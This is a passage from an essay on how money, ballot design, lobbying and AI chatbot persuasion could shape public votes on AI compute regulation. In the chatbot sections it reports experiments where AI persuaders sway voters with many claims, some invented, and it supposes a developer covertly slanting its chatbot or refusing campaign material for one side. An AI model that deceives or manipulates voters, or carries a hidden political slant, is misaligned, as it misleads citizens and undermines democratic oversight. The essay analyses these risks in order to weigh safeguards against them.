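In the 2020 vote on California's Proposition 22, the Yes campaign raised $205.37 million, about eleven times the No campaign's $18.88 million. The ten largest Yes contributions totaled $180 million and all came from five companies, while the largest No contribution was $1 million from a trade union (California Secretary of State, *Proposition 022*, 2020). *Uber, Lyft spend big, win in California vote about drivers* (Melley, 2020) reported that it was the most expensive ballot measure in the state's history. The measure passed with 58.6% of the vote,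 9,958,425 to 7,027,820.

The money decided the result only if it moved almost nine in every hundred voters from No to Yes. That is possible, since the Yes side outspent the No side eleven to one. But voters also had their own reasons to vote Yes, because many used the apps and the companies had warned them that fares would rise and services shrink if the measure failed.

The companies won despite two ordinary safeguards. The state published the donors' names, and the attorney general wrote the measure's title, which was unfavorable to the companies. The title read "Exempts App-Based Transportation and Delivery Companies from Providing Employee Benefits". The official summary was less help to voters, since a readability formula rated it as requiring six years of university education.

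Proposition 22 also lets the legislature amend it only with the votes of seven-eighths of each chamber and the governor's signature, and only to further its purpose. Any other change needs a new public vote. Six of the 40 state senators can block an amendment by the legislature. A union and four drivers sued, arguing among other things that nobody had told voters the measure would limit the legislature's power to let drivers bargain collectively. A judge struck the measure down in 2021. An appeals court restored it in 2023 but removed a clause that applied the seven-eighths rule to collective bargaining, and California's Supreme Court upheld the law in 2024.

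AI companies could copy this by sponsoring an initiative that creates a permit office but sets a compute limit no current project reaches, keeps fines small enough to ignore, and requires a seven-eighths legislative vote to tighten either. The initiative would look like regulation on the ballot. The legislature's best response would be to put a stricter measure on the same ballot, because in California, when two successful measures conflict, the one with more Yes votes prevails.

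Spending limits are harder to apply. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that states may not stop companies from spending on ballot measures. Britain did limit campaign spending in its 2016 referendum on EU membership, but the Electoral Commission did not find until 2018 that the main Leave campaign had exceeded its limit. The commission fined the campaign but the result stood, so such limits can help only by deterring campaigns that fear the penalty.

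### When the persuader is a chatbot

Unlike advertisements, chatbots can answer a voter's objections one by one. Hause Lin and colleagues tested this in experiments that *Nature* published in December 2025. In the American experiment, more than 2,000 people talked with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris version moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. In Canada and Poland the shift was about 10 points.

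A smaller study tested a topic closer to a compute referendum. Before Massachusetts voted on legalising psychedelic drugs, researchers had about 500 people talk to a chatbot that argued for or against the measure (Scientific American). Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that opinions moved by 10 to 14 points on average. Among sceptics who talked to the chatbot arguing in favour, support rose by nearly 15 points, according to Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions*. The effect was larger, probably because most Americans had made up their minds about Trump but not about psychedelics. Opinion on compute permits would be even less settled.

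Lin's participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, so it is unclear how far the effects would carry over to a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025). They had also agreed to take part, whereas a busy voter can close the chat.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well chatbots and skilled people persuade. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Some of the human persuaders were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. These debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

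| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the AI's lead a little, but the improvement could be due to chance. None of the 275 people assessed individually did better than the AI's average.

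The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense of whether their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

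An earlier British study with almost 77,000 participants, which *Science* published alongside Lin's work, found the same trade-off. Its most persuasive model moved opponents of a position by 25 points, but more persuasive models tended to be less accurate, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

These results partly contradict the best-known warning about AI and referendums. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026) describes a hypothetical campaign that gives each voter a story fitted to that voter's fears. In the experiments, the chatbots persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, some of them invented, rather than by tailoring the message. The results do not contradict the paper's other point, that AI can draft a legally sound proposal and direct the collection of signatures, so interests that could not previously afford to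 force a vote may soon be able to. That would also help the local groups that ran the data centre campaigns.

### How long persuasion lasts, and who controls it

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. A campaign is therefore likely to have more effect shortly before a vote than months earlier.

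Suppose 55% of voters support a compute scheme. In the experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI. If opponents' chatbots were as persuasive against the scheme, conversations with about one in five of its supporters just before polling day would remove its majority. If the conversations took place six months earlier and only 14% of the effect remained, the scheme would lose less than four percentage points even if every supporter had one, and it would still pass. This calculation overstates the danger because it ignores chatbots on the other side and assumes that people will argue with a chatbot for 15 minutes without being paid. But late conversations could matter, since more than half of voters in Ireland's 2024 referendums decided in the final week.

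A vote on compute would differ from other votes because the industry being voted on also makes chatbots that could persuade voters. A tobacco company that wants to influence a referendum has to buy advertising, which opponents can see and answer, whereas an AI developer's chatbot already talks privately with a large part of the electorate. If the developer instructed its chatbot to argue against permits, someone would probably leak the instruction. It could more easily let the chatbot stress the cost of permits whenever a user asked about them, or have it refuse to write campaign material for one side. Hackenburg and colleagues note that developers could gain power in this way even if every campaign had equal access to the technology.

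Bias can also be unintended. In a commentary on Lin's study, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai point out that gaps in a model's knowledge can lead it to spread more errors for one side than the other, even when it is instructed to be truthful. Rivalry between developers offers some protection. OpenAI's president and Anthropic's chief executive funded opposing political groups in 2026, so their companies might not want the same result. That protection would disappear if a proposed limit threatened all the developers.

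The proposed safeguards have had uneven results in tests:

| Safeguard | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI messages | Labels have not been found to make the messages less persuasive |
| Limiting AI to human speed and length | Removed the AI's lead over coached debaters, though it still moved opinion by almost 10 points |
| A compulsory gap between a petition and the vote | Untested, but effects do fade within months |
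| An official chatbot about the ballot | Made voters less overconfident in one experiment |

Altman proposes the compulsory gap so that campaigners cannot rush a proposal through while voters are angry. The gap would weaken that initial anger but do little about persuasion in the final week. The last row of the table comes from Ash, Galletta and Opocher, who compared voters who used a chatbot guide to ballot initiatives with voters who used the printed guide. The chatbot's users were about half as likely to be highly confident in wrong answers. An electoral commission could offer a similar chatbot for a compute referendum, but it would have to build it on a model from one of the affected companies or accept a weaker model. It could also put the same questions to every popular chatbot during the campaign and publish the answers side by side. This would at least expose crude bias, though it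 is unknown whether voters would pay attention.

### Control of an assembly

A campaign has to reach millions of people to change the result of a referendum, but it could reverse the decision of a 99-member assembly with 55 in favour by changing six minds. Choosing members by lottery protects against lobbying until the organisers have drawn the names, because nobody knows whom to lobby. After that, influence depends mostly on who has access to the members.

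Evaluations suggest that organisers influence the proposals without dictating them. Researchers led by the economist Louis-Gaëtan Giraudet observed the French climate convention and judged that its steering bodies contributed a good deal but left members free to choose. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, gave its members less freedom, because experts prepared many of the options and members mainly voted on them. In an assembly on compute, whoever drew up the list of options would decide whether members could choose a ban, or only a higher or lower permit threshold.

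In a Finnish experiment by Kim Strandberg and colleagues, small groups of like-minded people discussed a controversial subject. Their views became more extreme when they simply talked, but a facilitator and ground rules prevented this. The finding supports using trained facilitators, and it is also a reason to ask who trains them. Landemore's plan for a worldwide consultation would have AI systems do much of the facilitation, which looks like the riskiest part of the plan given Hackenburg's results.

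Organisers usually check their own neutrality by asking members, who tend to rate it highly, as they did in Lausanne. This is weak evidence, given how badly Hackenburg's participants judged the accuracy of what they were reading. Better checks do not depend on members noticing bias. An oversight group with supporters and opponents of a compute scheme can approve the list of speakers, so each side can block the other's attempts to slant it. Members can also call their own witnesses. In Germany, organisers of "planning cells", small panels chosen by lot, often run several panels on the same question at once and compare the answers. If they used different speakers and facilitators for each panel, they could also measure how much the organisers affect the result. Two or three such panels on compute would cost little compared with a referendum.

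None of these checks helps when a government asks a narrow question. Members can object, as Ireland's Convention did in a small way when it added two subjects of its own. A rule that lets members add a question is easy to adopt, and it gives a government some reason to ask the obvious question itself.

### Money and blocking votes in a legislature

Opponents of a treaty can try to get sympathetic legislators elected as well as persuade those in office. In 2026 two networks of American super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, tried to influence AI policy this way. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into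 2026 election* (2026) reports that half of the $80 million Public First had raised by then came from Anthropic. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of some of its donations in elections. Much of the money behind the campaign for regulation therefore also came from an AI developer, and strict rules can benefit a company that is better placed than its rivals to meet them.

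Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Their combined spending was little more than half of what the app companies spent on one Californian measure. Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law and was running for Congress. Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, and he lost the Democratic primary in June.

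Of the 48 candidates supported by Leading the Future, the industry's network, 41 won, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so the comparison is weak evidence of the effect of its money. Sledge calculates that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The campaign finance expert Rick Claypool told him that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked AI and data centres. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, report that a new group close to Leading the Future then spent $4.8 million on a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost a seat that her party normally holds easily.

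A donor may still gain from supporting a certain winner. In a field experiment, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had a political group ask congressional offices for meetings, and told only some offices that the people attending were donors. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to meet them when the office knew they were donors. But politicians who grant meetings to a group's donors or benefit from its spending do not have to support its policies. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on a candidate for governor who then came out in favour of state AI rules its donors opposed. In lobbying more broadly, Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed a sample of policy disputes in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found that the richer side won little more often than the poorer one. The side defending existing policy usually won.

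This matters for compute because no scheme exists yet, so opponents of one are defending existing policy. Leading the Future's spokesman made this point after the election when he said that regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". An interest group has to spend less to hold a smaller blocking group together. Opponents need 41 senators to stop an ordinary law and 34 to stop a treaty, while in the chip design by Aarne and Petrie a single approver can block a new rule.

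Governments often win over a blocking minority with concessions that can undermine the agreement. To win Republican votes for New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, President Barack Obama promised in 2010 to spend more than $80 billion over ten years on the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. Jon Kyl, the Republican senator who had pressed hardest for the money, voted against the treaty, but enough of his colleagues supported it for it to be ratified. To win votes for a compute treaty, a government might offer subsidised chips for military projects that the treaty exempts.

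Disclosure is the main safeguard, and it works only in part. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, which a watchdog alleges breaks federal disclosure rules. Reporters still traced enough of the money to embarrass the donors, and Brockman dropped a planned gift of $25 million after his employees objected. This is better evidence that publicity restrains spending than Proposition 22, which voters approved even though they could see who was paying.

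Rules against changing the text have a mixed record as well. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its articles, which should have stopped legislators from rejecting the parts they disliked. Congress got around this by passing a law that lets the president refuse an inspection. Congress has used a stronger rule for trade agreements. For long periods, it set the goals in advance and promised to vote on the finished text by a deadline without amending it. The North American Free Trade Agreement passed in 1993 under such a rule, but President Bill Clinton still won over members from Florida with separate promises on sugar, citrus and vegetables. Congress could handle a compute agreement the same way, but lobbyists would then focus on side letters containing promises like these. Requiring the government to publish every side letter before the vote would let the public see what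 it had promised to win its majority.
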